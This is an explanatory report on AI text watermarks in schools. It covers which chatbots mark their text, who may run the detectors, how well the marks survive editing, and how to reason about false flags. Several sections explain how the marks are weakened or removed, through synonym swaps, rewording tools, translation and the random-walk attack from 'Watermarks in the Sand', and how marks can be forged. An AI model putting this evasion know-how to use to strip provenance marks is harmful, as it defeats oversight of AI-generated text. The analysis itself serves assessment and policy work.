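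OpenAI keeps the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", but anyone can use its tool for checking images and audio, which it describes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The caution about text seems justified, because Dao and colleagues found that textGrain and SynthID can both flag more than 1% of unwatermarked text, the rate they are set to.

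Outside the EU, Claude and Gemini now watermark their text, and ChatGPT by default does not. In 2023 OpenAI worried about the opposite situation, in which its own product was watermarked and a rival's was not.

### Gemini: marked, but closed to schools

Google has been marking chatbot text for longer than the other two, but schools have no obvious way to use the mark. Google also marks text from its API. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone first replied that API text had no watermark, then checked with the team and said that text from both the API and Google AI Studio, a site for trying out the models, does have one. If developers got contradictory answers, a school is unlikely to know which essays should carry a mark.

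Anyone can now use Google's watermark detector, but it checks only images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. When Google launched the detector as a website in 2025, it also accepted text, but journalists, media professionals and researchers had to join a waiting list, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. The checking tool in the Gemini app is also limited to images, video and audio, as Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains.

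Google has published its SynthID text software for anyone to use, as InfoQ (2026) reports, but teachers can't use it to check for Gemini's watermark without Google's secret key. The software lets developers watermark text from models they run themselves, with keys they choose.

Google announced in July that it would sign the Code (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). It therefore has to mark its text and make that text detectable, though not necessarily by teachers.

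### The other providers

Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have also signed the Code's section for providers, but it is less clear whether they watermark text. Microsoft launched watermarks for its Copilot assistant early in 2026, but its *Enable watermarks for AI-generated content for M365 Copilot* (2026) mentions only video, audio and images. Text from Claude models used through Microsoft's cloud service carries Anthropic's watermark, and OpenAI has said it is working with cloud partners to offer textGrain, but neither fact shows whether an essay from Copilot is watermarked.

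InfoQ reports that Meta attaches signed metadata, a record of a file's origin, to synthetic media. This metadata is useful for photographs, but it is attached to the file, not the words, so it is lost when a student copies text from a chat window into a document. Mistral has published a watermark detector, but it is unclear whether its own chatbot marks every answer.

xAI, which makes Grok, was not on the Commission's list on 18 November, and neither were the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. That doesn't exempt them. Article 50(2) binds any provider that offers such a system in the EU, and a company could mark its text without signing anything. But a school has no public commitment from these three to rely on. TIMEWELL describes Grok as slower than Claude to add a watermark to text.

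Without the companies' keys, it is hard to tell which of them met the December deadline, so most of what is known comes from the companies. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Provider and chatbot | Signed the Code as a provider | Is chatbot text marked? | Where? | Who may run the text detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | Worldwide | Approved organisations, including educational ones |
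| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Rollout began in October | EU only; API customers elsewhere can opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | App, website and API, with no regional limit announced | No public tool for text |
| Mistral | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Not confirmed; images, audio and video only | Not confirmed | None announced |
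| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None announced |
| xAI (Grok) | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None announced |
| DeepSeek | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None announced |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None announced |

Each company's detector can find only marks made with that company's key, so a school that wants to check for several chatbots has to apply to several companies. Signatories have to make their detection systems interoperable by 2 February 2027, according to Compliance Hub, a website about regulation. This could eventually let one tool check for several companies' marks, but it would not by itself give schools the right to use that tool.

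### One essay in Ohio and one in Amsterdam

Suppose a teacher in Ohio has a 600-word essay that doesn't sound like the student who handed it in. The essay is roughly 800 tokens, which is long enough for a watermark, but the teacher doesn't know which chatbot the student used, if any. If the student used ChatGPT in the ordinary way, the essay has no mark, so access to OpenAI's detector wouldn't help. If the student used Gemini, the essay probably has a mark, but the teacher can't check for it. If the student used Claude, the essay has a mark and the school might be able to use the detector, but Anthropic has to approve the school first.

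A lecturer in Amsterdam with a similar essay has a better chance of finding a watermark. ChatGPT text may now carry one there, so the university could check for two companies' watermarks if both approved its applications. But OpenAI decides whether to mark text based on the user, not on where the essay is due, so a student who used ChatGPT while at home in the United States may have submitted unmarked text.

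The University of Amsterdam also has its own chatbot, which runs on outside models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hemmer reports in *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* that the university is investigating whether the companies' watermarks survive its software. If that software uses OpenAI's API, the university may first have to switch the watermark on. It is also checking whether running the chatbot makes it a provider under the AI Act, which might require further measures. Universities that run their own chatbots could therefore be responsible for marking the text their lecturers want to check.

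A hypothetical example shows how much the two places differ. Suppose ten students in each place had a chatbot write an essay. Six used ChatGPT, two used Gemini, one used Claude and one used DeepSeek. Suppose also that DeepSeek leaves no mark and that OpenAI's EU rollout is complete.

| | Ohio | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Essays with a watermark | 3 | 9 |
| Essays the school could check if Anthropic approved it | 1 | 1 |
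| Essays the school could check if OpenAI approved it too | 1 | 7 |

Without any approvals, neither school could check any essays. The Amsterdam figure of seven also depends on OpenAI accepting a university that wants to investigate its own students, and OpenAI has not said it will.

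## Does a watermark survive what students do to the text?

The counts for Ohio and Amsterdam assumed that teachers received each essay exactly as the chatbot wrote it. Many students change the text first, and most changes remove some of the evidence a detector relies on. The most useful figures on how much evidence remains come from OpenAI, which published its tests of textGrain in October 2026.

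### What OpenAI measured

All of OpenAI's rates are for a target false positive rate of 1%. Even when the text was copied and pasted unchanged, the detector caught only about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones.

To test editing, OpenAI replaced words with synonyms in 400-token texts. According to 樊, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when it replaced 25%. In a 300-word answer, that would mean replacing about 30 or 75 words. The 92% starting rate is slightly below the 95% for psychology, presumably because this test used other passages.

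The share of the watermark's signal lost is larger than the share of words changed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the cut-off lies 2.33 standard deviations above the score expected by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a detection rate of 92% means that the average marked text scores 3.73 standard deviations above chance. Changing 10% of the words cut detection to 66%, which corresponds to an average of 2.74 and a loss of about 27% of the signal. Changing 25% cut detection to 17%, which corresponds to an average of 1.37 and a loss of about 63%.

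The likely reason is that the detector computes each token's random numbers from the key and the preceding tokens. Changing a word removes the evidence from that word and from the next few tokens, because the detector computes the wrong random numbers for them. If each replacement removed the evidence from three tokens, 0.9³ or 73% of the signal would survive the lighter edit and 0.75³ or 42% would survive the heavier one. The measured rates imply that 73% and 37% survived.

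The light editing students actually do may weaken the watermark less than scattered synonyms do. A student who rewrites only 30 words of the introduction keeps about 90% of the signal, which would give a detection rate of roughly 85%. Changing a word here and there throughout the essay is closer to OpenAI's test.

At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives detection rates of about 74% for the unedited texts, 36% after the lighter edit and 4% after the heavier one. Detection rates may also differ by language. Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that settings tuned on English cannot simply be reused for Chinese, and the same caution seems reasonable for essays in Dutch or Polish.

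### Longer essays keep more of the signal

Most essays are longer than 300 words. A watermark's score, measured in standard deviations above chance, grows with the square root of the text's length, so it should double when an essay is four times as long. The first row of this table shows OpenAI's results, and the other rows extrapolate from them on that assumption. All rows use a false positive rate of 1%.

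| Length | Unedited | 10% of words changed | 25% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words (measured) | 92% | 66% | 17% |
| 600 words (estimate) | over 99% | 94% | 35% |
| 1,200 words (estimate) | over 99% | over 99% | 66% |
| 2,400 words (estimate) | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

These estimates are probably too high. Starting from the 80% detection rate for 200-token psychology passages, the same method would predict 98% at 400 tokens, but OpenAI measured 95%. Some passages carry a much weaker watermark than others, and extra length does less to make them detectable. If each doubling of length improved detection only as much as it did between 200 and 400 tokens, the detector would catch about 43%, rather than 66%, of 1,200-word essays with a quarter of their words changed. That is still more than twice the rate for 300-word essays.

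Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee give the argument about length a firmer basis by modelling editing, paraphrasing and mixing with human writing in the same way. In each case, a share ε of the tokens still depends on the watermark key, and the rest match it only by chance. If longer texts are no more predictable than short ones, a text of n tokens remains detectable in principle as long as ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If an essay is four times as long, only half as large a share of its tokens has to keep the mark.

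Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that when a fixed share of the text keeps its mark, their alternative detector's miss rate falls faster than that of textGrain's own detector as the text gets longer. Their detector doesn't require an estimate of how much the student edited. OpenAI might therefore improve on its published rates without changing the watermark. The proof concerns very long texts, though, so the gain for a two-page essay could be small.

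### Mixing, translating and rewording

When students mix chatbot text with their own paragraphs, their words add random variation to the detector's score but no watermark signal. Suppose an essay includes 300 unedited words from ChatGPT that would have a 92% chance of detection on their own. If the student adds 300 original words and the detector scores the whole essay, the chance of detection falls to about 62%. With 900 original words, it falls to about 32%.

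Scoring each part of the essay separately would help. If the detector divided the 1,200-word essay into four parts and used a stricter cut-off for each to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, it would catch the pasted text about 82% of the time. This assumes that the pasted text exactly fills one of the four parts. If the student has spread it over the essay in single sentences, dividing the essay makes little difference.

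Translation is more damaging because it replaces almost every token. If a marked English essay is translated into German, the German text matches the English model's key only by chance. The companies also warn that translation may remove the mark, but they don't say how often. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by United Nations University, the mark may not survive in text that someone has "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing". 樊 lists translation, rewriting and cutting text short as possible causes of missed textGrain marks.

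A translated essay may still carry a watermark, since the model that translates it can add its own. If a student in the EU asks Claude for an English essay and ChatGPT for a German version, Claude's watermark will probably disappear and OpenAI's may replace it. A school with access only to Anthropic's detector would then find no watermark.

Rewording with another tool works in much the same way, except that some of the original phrases may remain. In 2024, before it had released any text watermark, OpenAI conceded that a third-party rewording tool could effectively remove one, TechRadar reported. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes research from 2023 with mixed results. Krishna and colleagues tested paraphrasing with a second AI system, which can erase the first system's mark. Kirchenbauer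 and colleagues, in a follow-up study of their green-list watermark, found that paraphrases often left stretches of text long enough to carry it.

How much of the watermark survives therefore depends on the length of the text and how much of its wording the tool keeps. The textGrain tests suggest that thorough rewording would leave very little. If each replacement again spoils three tokens, changing half the words in a 300-word text would reduce the detection rate to about 3%, barely above the 1% of unmarked texts that the detector flags by mistake.

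### Claude and Gemini

There is less public evidence on Claude and Gemini. No independent test of how well either chatbot's deployed watermark survives editing appears to have been published by early December 2026. Such tests are difficult because, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out, only the provider with the secret key can check for its watermark. Researchers given access to Anthropic's detector could run these tests on Claude, but their results would still depend on Anthropic's software.

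The closest evidence comes from research on related schemes. Since Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a good test of that scheme would be relevant to both chatbots. It would not be conclusive for either, because the companies may use different settings and one model's writing may be more predictable than the other's.

The companies' comparisons disagree about whose watermark is best. Rijo reports that OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. Mistral ranks its new watermark above both, based on unedited answers of 256 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with settings that reduced the variety between repeated answers by a similar amount for each scheme. Each company may be right about its own test, but a ranking on unedited answers doesn't show which watermark would best survive a student's revisions.

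### The European Commission's study

Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, completed the Commission's study in January 2026, before textGrain came out. It assesses methods of marking and detecting AI text on five criteria:

- effectiveness, meaning how well a method distinguishes AI text from human writing;
- robustness, meaning how mature it is and how well it withstands editing;
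- reliability, meaning how consistent it is across uses and how hard it is to forge;
- accessibility, meaning how easily people can run a check and understand the result;
- interoperability, meaning whether one detector could serve several providers.

Puccetti rates the effectiveness of watermarking "very high", the second-best of five grades, and that of AI-text classifiers one grade lower. Watermarks are only "mildly reliant" on text length, although their performance drops sharply below 30 to 50 words. These are qualitative judgements of whole families of methods on generic text, so a particular watermark could still perform poorly on edited schoolwork.

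Puccetti's study rates a watermark's resilience to editing by how many words someone has to change in a text of about 200 words before detection gets worse. The scale runs from any change at all to half the words. OpenAI's texts were somewhat longer, which should have made the watermark easier to detect, but changing 10% of the words still lowered detection by 26 percentage points. This seems to put textGrain near the bottom of the scale, at "mildly resilient".

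Some research watermarks have done much better. Puccetti cites a 2023 scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that reliably detected marked text from as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits replaced up to half of them. The scheme takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of the preceding words, so changing one word doesn't disrupt the watermark in the words around it. But its performance also depended heavily on entropy, and random edits differ from a student's revisions.

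Puccetti concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately but that none meets them all. The main conflict is between surviving edits and resisting forgery. If a watermark survives substantial editing, someone can change a few words of a harmless marked answer to make it offensive, and the result will still carry the provider's mark. Marks that reveal any change, such as a digital signature attached to a file, prevent this but are easy to remove.

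A watermark that survived after a student replaced half the words would catch more disguised copying, but it would also flag work to which the student had contributed a great deal. Puccetti uses half the words as an admittedly arbitrary limit for testing, and suggests that a threshold of this kind should separate AI-written text from text the AI only helped write.

### Why no watermark can survive everything

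Better engineering could improve these rates, but only up to a point, according to Zhang, Edelman and colleagues' *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark "strong" if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A "weak" watermark has to survive only specified changes, at minimum copying and pasting. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

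One assumption is that the person removing the watermark can judge how well a text answers the original request, up to the standard of the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues represent this judgment as a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for an answer y to a prompt x. They argue that the assumption is realistic because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and the watermarked model could itself do the checking.

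The other assumption is that there is a way to make small random changes to an answer with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality. A long series of these changes must also be able to reach a broad range of good answers, not just close variants of the original.

If both hold, an efficient procedure can turn a marked answer y into another answer y′ such that Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) and y′ is very probably unmarked. The procedure works without the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

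The proof assumes that the detector rarely flags honest students' work. Such a detector must leave unflagged nearly all the essays that would earn a good grade on a given question, so the marked ones are a small minority. If a student makes enough random changes, keeping the essay good at each step, the result will almost certainly be unmarked. The final essay can make a different argument from the original, as long as it would get the same grade. A watermark based on meaning instead of individual words, which Li Xiang considers a promising direction for research, might survive ordinary rewording better, but the theorem would apply to it too.

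Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three research watermarks in news text from Llama 2, a small open-weight model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. All three averages ended below 1.645, the detection cut-off for a lenient false positive rate of 5%. The original texts did slightly better in quality comparisons by GPT-4. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, but they include only texts from which the procedure had removed the watermark.

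Puccetti reports that a later systematic evaluation by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) found that watermarks can resist the attack in practice. This doesn't refute the theorem, which only covers cases where its assumptions hold, but it suggests that they hold less often than Zhang and colleagues expected. One possible reason is that many small changes that each look harmless can add up to a worse text. However, Zhang and colleagues also predicted that better models would make the assumptions easier to satisfy, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2023.

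### What rewriting costs the student

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. Zhang and colleagues accept that these can make cheating on assignments more expensive or inconvenient, though they "will not foil a determined attacker". Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* likewise describes making evasion harder as the realistic goal, and predicts that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

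Removing a watermark by hand is laborious. Changing a quarter of a 1,200-word essay means finding 300 replacements that fit, which probably requires reading the essay closely, and by the estimates above the detector might still catch roughly half of such essays. Rewording software does most of this work, leaving the student to check that the result still makes sense. Using a chatbot that adds no watermark takes even less effort.

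Li Xiang told 樊 that textGrain's main practical use at present is against people who paste in AI text unchanged. Some students do that, but in HEPI's latest survey about twice as many said they had edited generated text before putting it into assessed work. HEPI didn't ask why they edited it. Students who want an essay to sound like their own writing, or to fit what the lecturer taught, may weaken a watermark without knowing it is there.

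## What can a school conclude when a detector does or does not find a mark?

Suppose a school has access to a provider's detector, and the detector finds a watermark in a student's essay. The school might take this as evidence for any of four claims:

- the model produced some of the wording;
- the model wrote most of the essay;
- the model supplied the ideas;
- the student broke the rules.

A positive result is direct evidence only that the model produced some of the wording. Anthropic describes marked content as text that "may have been processed by Claude", according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026), and its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

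| What the student did | Is a mark likely? | Who chose most of the words? | Whose ideas are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in a chatbot's essay | Yes | The chatbot | The chatbot's |
| Had a chatbot translate the student's own essay | Yes | The chatbot | The student's |
| Had a chatbot proofread the student's own essay | Probably not | The student | The student's |
| Asked a chatbot for an outline, then wrote the essay alone | No | The student | Partly the chatbot's |

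A history teacher may not mind a translated essay, but a French teacher who is testing whether the student can write French will. A student who asks a model for an outline breaks the rules only if the teacher has banned outlines. The detector will probably miss a banned outline, but it could find a mark in the essay of a student who was allowed to use a long outline and copied a few sentences from it.

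A mark also doesn't show who used the model, as the LessWrong forum post *Watermarks are statistical signals not authenticity layers* points out. A tutor or a partner in a group project may have run the text through Claude. A student who quotes at length from a website written with Claude will hand in marked text without having used a chatbot.

### Wording and intellectual contribution

In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp (2026) summarises an argument, developed with Savulescu, Schüklenk and Porsdam Mann, that better detectors would not solve this problem. They argue that even a technically perfect watermark would show only that a model influenced the wording, while people who look for AI text usually want to know who did the thinking and who deserves the credit. Words and ideas can come from different sources, so the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with how much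 a person contributed.

The translated essay and the outline are opposite examples of this. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a philosopher's article in Monash Lens, adds that the same kind of mark appears on a paper whose hard-won ideas Claude put into fluent English and on an essay that a student generated by uploading the assignment instructions.

These examples don't show how poorly wording and contribution correlate among students, which would have to be measured. Earp and colleagues write mainly about academic publishing, where a sound argument is valuable whoever phrased it. Schools often set essays so that students have to find the words themselves, which makes evidence about wording more relevant. Earp and colleagues also accept that imperfect evidence of AI use can help investigators look into possible rule-breaking. A mark can therefore be a good reason to ask a student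 how the essay was produced, even though it doesn't establish this.

### How many flagged students are innocent?

A detector can also flag human writing, because some of it matches the key by chance. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, and 300 of them were written by a chatbot whose mark the school can check for. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written essays. It catches 92% of the chatbot's essays if students leave them unedited and 17% if students replace a quarter of the words, as in OpenAI's tests of 300-word texts.

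| | Unedited (92% detected) | A quarter of words changed (17% detected) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays flagged | 276 | 51 |
| Honest essays flagged | 7 | 7 |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 2.5% | 12% |
| Machine-written essays missed | 24 | 249 |
| Share of unflagged essays that are machine-written | 3.3% | 26% |

The number of honest essays flagged stays at seven because what the cheats do to their text has no effect on anyone else's. But when students edit, those seven are a larger share of a smaller total. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. If r is the share of essays that are machine-written, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged essay is honest is

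(1 − r)f / ((1 − r)f + rd).

The result depends heavily on r, which no school knows. If only 50 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the detector would wrongly flag between nine and ten honest ones. It would correctly flag 46 machine-written essays if students left the text unedited, but only eight or nine after the heavier editing. With the heavier editing, a flagged essay would be slightly more likely to be honest than machine-written.

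The risk to each student also grows with every submission. At a false positive rate of 1%, an honest student has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false flag over ten essays, and a 33% chance over 40. If the school checks each essay for three companies' marks, each at that same rate, the risk over ten essays rises to 26%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. This is reasonable for watermarks, since an honest student's words match the key only by chance, but less so for AI-text classifiers, which rely on style. A student whose writing resembles a chatbot's in one essay will probably write that way in the next, so a classifier is likely to wrongly flag fewer students, but to flag the same ones repeatedly.

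### Choosing a threshold

A school could require stronger evidence before it treats an essay as marked. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch about 74% of machine-written essays if they were unedited and 4% after the heavier edit, according to the estimates in the section on editing. Among the 1,000 essays, it would then flag 222 of the 300 machine-written ones if they were unedited, or 12 after the heavier edit. It would also flag fewer than one honest essay on average. With unedited text, the school would miss 54 more machine-written essays to avoid about six false flags. An honest student's risk of a false flag over ten essays would fall to 1%.

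Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend that a school first decide the highest false positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to meet it. They suggest a low limit for education, even though more AI text will get through. The right limit also depends on what follows a flag. A rate of 1% may be tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation, but even 0.1% is hard to justify if a flag leads straight to a penalty.

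A detector's score is more useful than a yes or no, because an essay just above the threshold and one far above it both count as positive. A long passage may match the watermark key so closely that coincidence is practically impossible, but the student may still have had permission to use a language model to translate it. Schools also need error rates from the provider, and The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic had published none for its watermark.

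### Why a negative result clears nobody

In the example, 30% of all essays were machine-written. A negative result lowers the chance that a particular essay is machine-written to 3.3% if students leave their text unedited, but only to 26% if they edit heavily. The 3.3% figure assumes that every machine-written essay came from a chatbot whose mark the school can check for. If half of the machine-written essays came from chatbots without a mark, about 19% of the unflagged essays would be machine-written, even if the school detected 92% of the marked ones.

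Students can also obtain a negative result on purpose. Earp notes that commercial services already advertise the removal of text watermarks. The Monash Lens article raises the concern that if people treat watermark detection as the authoritative test, technically skilled AI users could find it even easier to escape suspicion. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of innocence. But it would be just as wrong to count a missing mark against the student, since an honest essay would normally produce the same result.

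### When students may use some AI

Many teachers let students use a chatbot to correct their grammar but not to write the essay. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a watermark detector in such a class, using 8,884 essays by non-native speakers on eight questions and 385 essays by native speakers on 273 topics, all between 250 and 400 words long.

Two small open-weight models then edited the essays according to seven instructions. The lightest was to correct only spelling and grammar, others were to improve clarity, logic or transitions, and the heaviest was to expand the student's text into a full essay. The models watermarked their output with either Aaronson's rule or a green list. The main results come from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with Aaronson's rule.

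In a sample of 200 essays, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human writing flagged 4% of the essays when they were unedited and 25.5% after grammar correction. If the teacher had allowed grammar correction, about a quarter of the students who followed the rules would have come under suspicion.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that proofreading leaves little trace, because a 5% threshold is so lenient that a small trace is enough to trigger it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the same corrected essays would trigger a 1% threshold about 9% of the time and a 0.1% threshold about 2% of the time.

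Xie and colleagues propose comparing each new essay with essays known to have followed the rules, instead of with purely human writing. The method is called conformal prediction. A teacher collects n past essays, applies the permitted kind of AI editing to them and runs the detector on each. If k of them carry a mark at least as strong as the new essay's, the new essay gets the value

(1 + k) / (n + 1),

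and the teacher flags it if the value is 5% or less. With 50 comparison essays, a new essay that only one of them matches gets 2/51, or 3.9%, and is flagged. If two of them match it, the value is 5.9% and the student is left alone. Provided that the new essay and the comparison essays are of the same kind, this wrongly flags at most 5% of students who kept to the rules, whatever the distribution of the detector's scores.

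The simulation covered three kinds of classroom. These results are for a teacher who permits only grammar correction.

| Classroom | Comparison essays | Rule-abiding essays wrongly flagged (target: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large class answering a question used before | 30, 50 or 200 on the same question | About 5% or less on average |
| Small classes with varied topics | 30, 50 or 200, grouped by topic | About 5% or less on average |
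| Mixed class with few non-native speakers | 385 by native speakers and 5, 15 or 30 by non-native speakers | 12–13% of non-native speakers' essays; 6–10% after a statistical correction |

In the mixed class, using one threshold for everybody wrongly flagged non-native speakers at more than twice the rate the teacher intended. This unfairness, which is not obvious from the watermark's mathematics, arises when students ask for the same permitted corrections. The model changes more words in the non-native speakers' essays and so leaves a stronger mark. The detector doesn't mistake their own writing for a machine's. Giving more weight to comparison essays that resemble theirs reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

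Detection worked best when the model had done far more than the teacher allowed. If the teacher allowed only grammar correction, the method caught nearly every essay that the model had expanded, even with 30 comparison essays. It caught fewer than half of the essays in which the model had corrected grammar and smoothed awkward sentences. Looser rules also made violations harder to detect. When the method had only 30 essays by non-native speakers for comparison, it caught 99.9% of expanded essays under the grammar-only rule, but 67.8% when the teacher also allowed the model to improve transitions and flow.

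The method would be harder to use in a real classroom. Xie and colleagues had the model edit each finished essay once, while students often go back and forth with a chatbot as they write. The comparison essays also need to come from the same model that the students used, which a teacher would rarely know. A 5% target for false positives is high for accusations of cheating, because a student who follows the rules could have up to a 40% chance of being falsely flagged at least once over ten essays. A 1% target would require at least 99 comparison essays, more than most teachers have for one assignment, because the smallest value the method can produce with n comparison essays is 1/(n + 1).

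### How AI-text classifiers compare

Schools can use a classifier on text from any chatbot, whether or not the text carries a mark, and the best classifiers are now much more accurate than their reputation suggests. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago with no declared financial interest in the results, tested three commercial classifiers (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and had four chatbot models write a matching passage for each.

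One of their measures is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen AI passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Pangram got at least 0.9979 for every combination of model and type of text. GPTZero's lowest result was 0.96, while the open-source program did no better than guessing in most categories. Pangram was the only product that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Pangram still worked when the researchers disguised the AI passages with StealthGPT, a tool designed to fool classifiers.

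By this evidence, a good classifier may catch more edited chatbot text than a watermark detector does. But the human passages in the test were news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, not student essays. About half came from novels published before 2000, and those passages should be easy to tell apart from a chatbot's work. Even wrongly flagging none of the 200 blog posts would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.5% for blogs. The test also compared fully human passages with fully generated ones, so it doesn't show how the products handle an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished.

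The test also did not include a separate group of non-native writers, for whom older classifiers did very badly. In 2023, Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. The same detectors correctly classified almost all of the comparison essays by native speakers, as Earp recounts. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Goldbach and Do, 2026) cites the 61% as a warning to universities today. The figure is good evidence about the detectors of 2023 but a poor estimate for current ones, which work differently and have new training data.

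The bias may not have disappeared, however. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites two studies from 2025 that found a bias against students whose first language isn't English. A university that wants to use a classifier would have to test that product on essays by its own students, including those who write in a second language.

### Universities that have dropped classifiers

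Waterloo switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, in September 2025. Washington State University cancelled its contract for the same tool in February 2026. Davis (2026), the university's vice provost, explains in the memo *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that staff ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in one term. The university calculated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the low end of Turnitin's estimate, the detector would have wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them.

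That calculation assumes every submission was written by a human. If 30% were machine-written, there would still be about 1,040 false flags in one term. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended with the student found not responsible because the detector's result was the only evidence.

Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse detection software, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Nine South African universities described their policies for Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had stopped using detectors, one had never started, and many stressed that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct. These universities are not typical, since Turnitin had more than 16,000 institutional customers in 2025 (Undark, 2025), though not all of them necessarily use its AI detector.

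Dropping a detector also causes problems. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the Washington State faculty senate's website, criticizes the university for doing so mid-semester and without warning. Teachers of online and writing-heavy courses felt especially unsupported. They can't simply rely on their own judgement instead. Davis cites research in which even people experienced with AI mistook 4% or more of human texts for machine-written ones.

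### Forged marks

Human writing can carry a mark through forgery as well as coincidence. Earp reports that researchers have queried a watermarked model many times and learned enough about its pattern to make other text appear watermarked. Someone could in principle use this method to frame a student, but it probably accounts for very few positive results, because it takes far more skill and effort than most people with a classroom grudge would put in.

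Forgery matters more as an argument in a hearing. A very low false positive rate means that honest writing rarely matches the key by accident, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately imitates the pattern. A student may therefore say that somebody forged the mark, and the panel can't refute this with the detector's score. It would have to consider whether anyone had the opportunity, the ability and a reason to tamper with the essay.

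### Detector results as evidence

Courts have mostly examined how universities reached their decisions, rather than how accurate the detectors were. In January 2026, a New York trial judge annulled a misconduct finding against a first-year student (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). Turnitin had given his essay an AI score of 100%, but two other detectors his parents tried both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

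The university upheld the accusation without considering the parents' results. The same officer issued the decision and handled the appeal, and the student had no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, though the university's code promised him that chance. The professor had meanwhile emailed the student to recommend that he contest the decision. The judge held that this email undermined the accusation and ordered the university to clear the student's record. She did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was reliable.

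Students can sometimes overturn a penalty without going to court. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. By contrast, Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal from a master's programme over an AI-written thesis, in a case that involved fabricated references.

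The Netherlands has gone furthest in setting a standard of proof. In three rulings in the summer of 2026, the Council of State, its highest court for education cases, held that a university must establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt". Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports that all three cases were based on faulty references rather than a detector's score.

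- A student in Groningen said that ChatGPT had introduced errors while reorganising his bibliography. He could show an earlier version without them, and the judge found three disputed sources with a simple online search. The court cleared him of fraud.
- A student in Rotterdam had ChatGPT compile her bibliographies. Her programme allowed AI only with a declaration of how students had used it, but she submitted none for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. She lost.
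- A student in Maastricht denied using AI and blamed incomplete notes for her errors. The judge couldn't find the errors in those notes and concluded that fraud was the best explanation, though there was no conclusive proof. She lost too.

The Maastricht case shows that "beyond reasonable doubt" doesn't require certainty. The court weighed the student's explanation against the evidence and found the explanation implausible. A watermark could be part of the evidence in a similar case. If a student denied ever using a chatbot and a long essay carried a very strong mark, the panel would have good reason to doubt the denial. The same mark would give little reason to doubt a student who said from the start that Claude had translated the essay.

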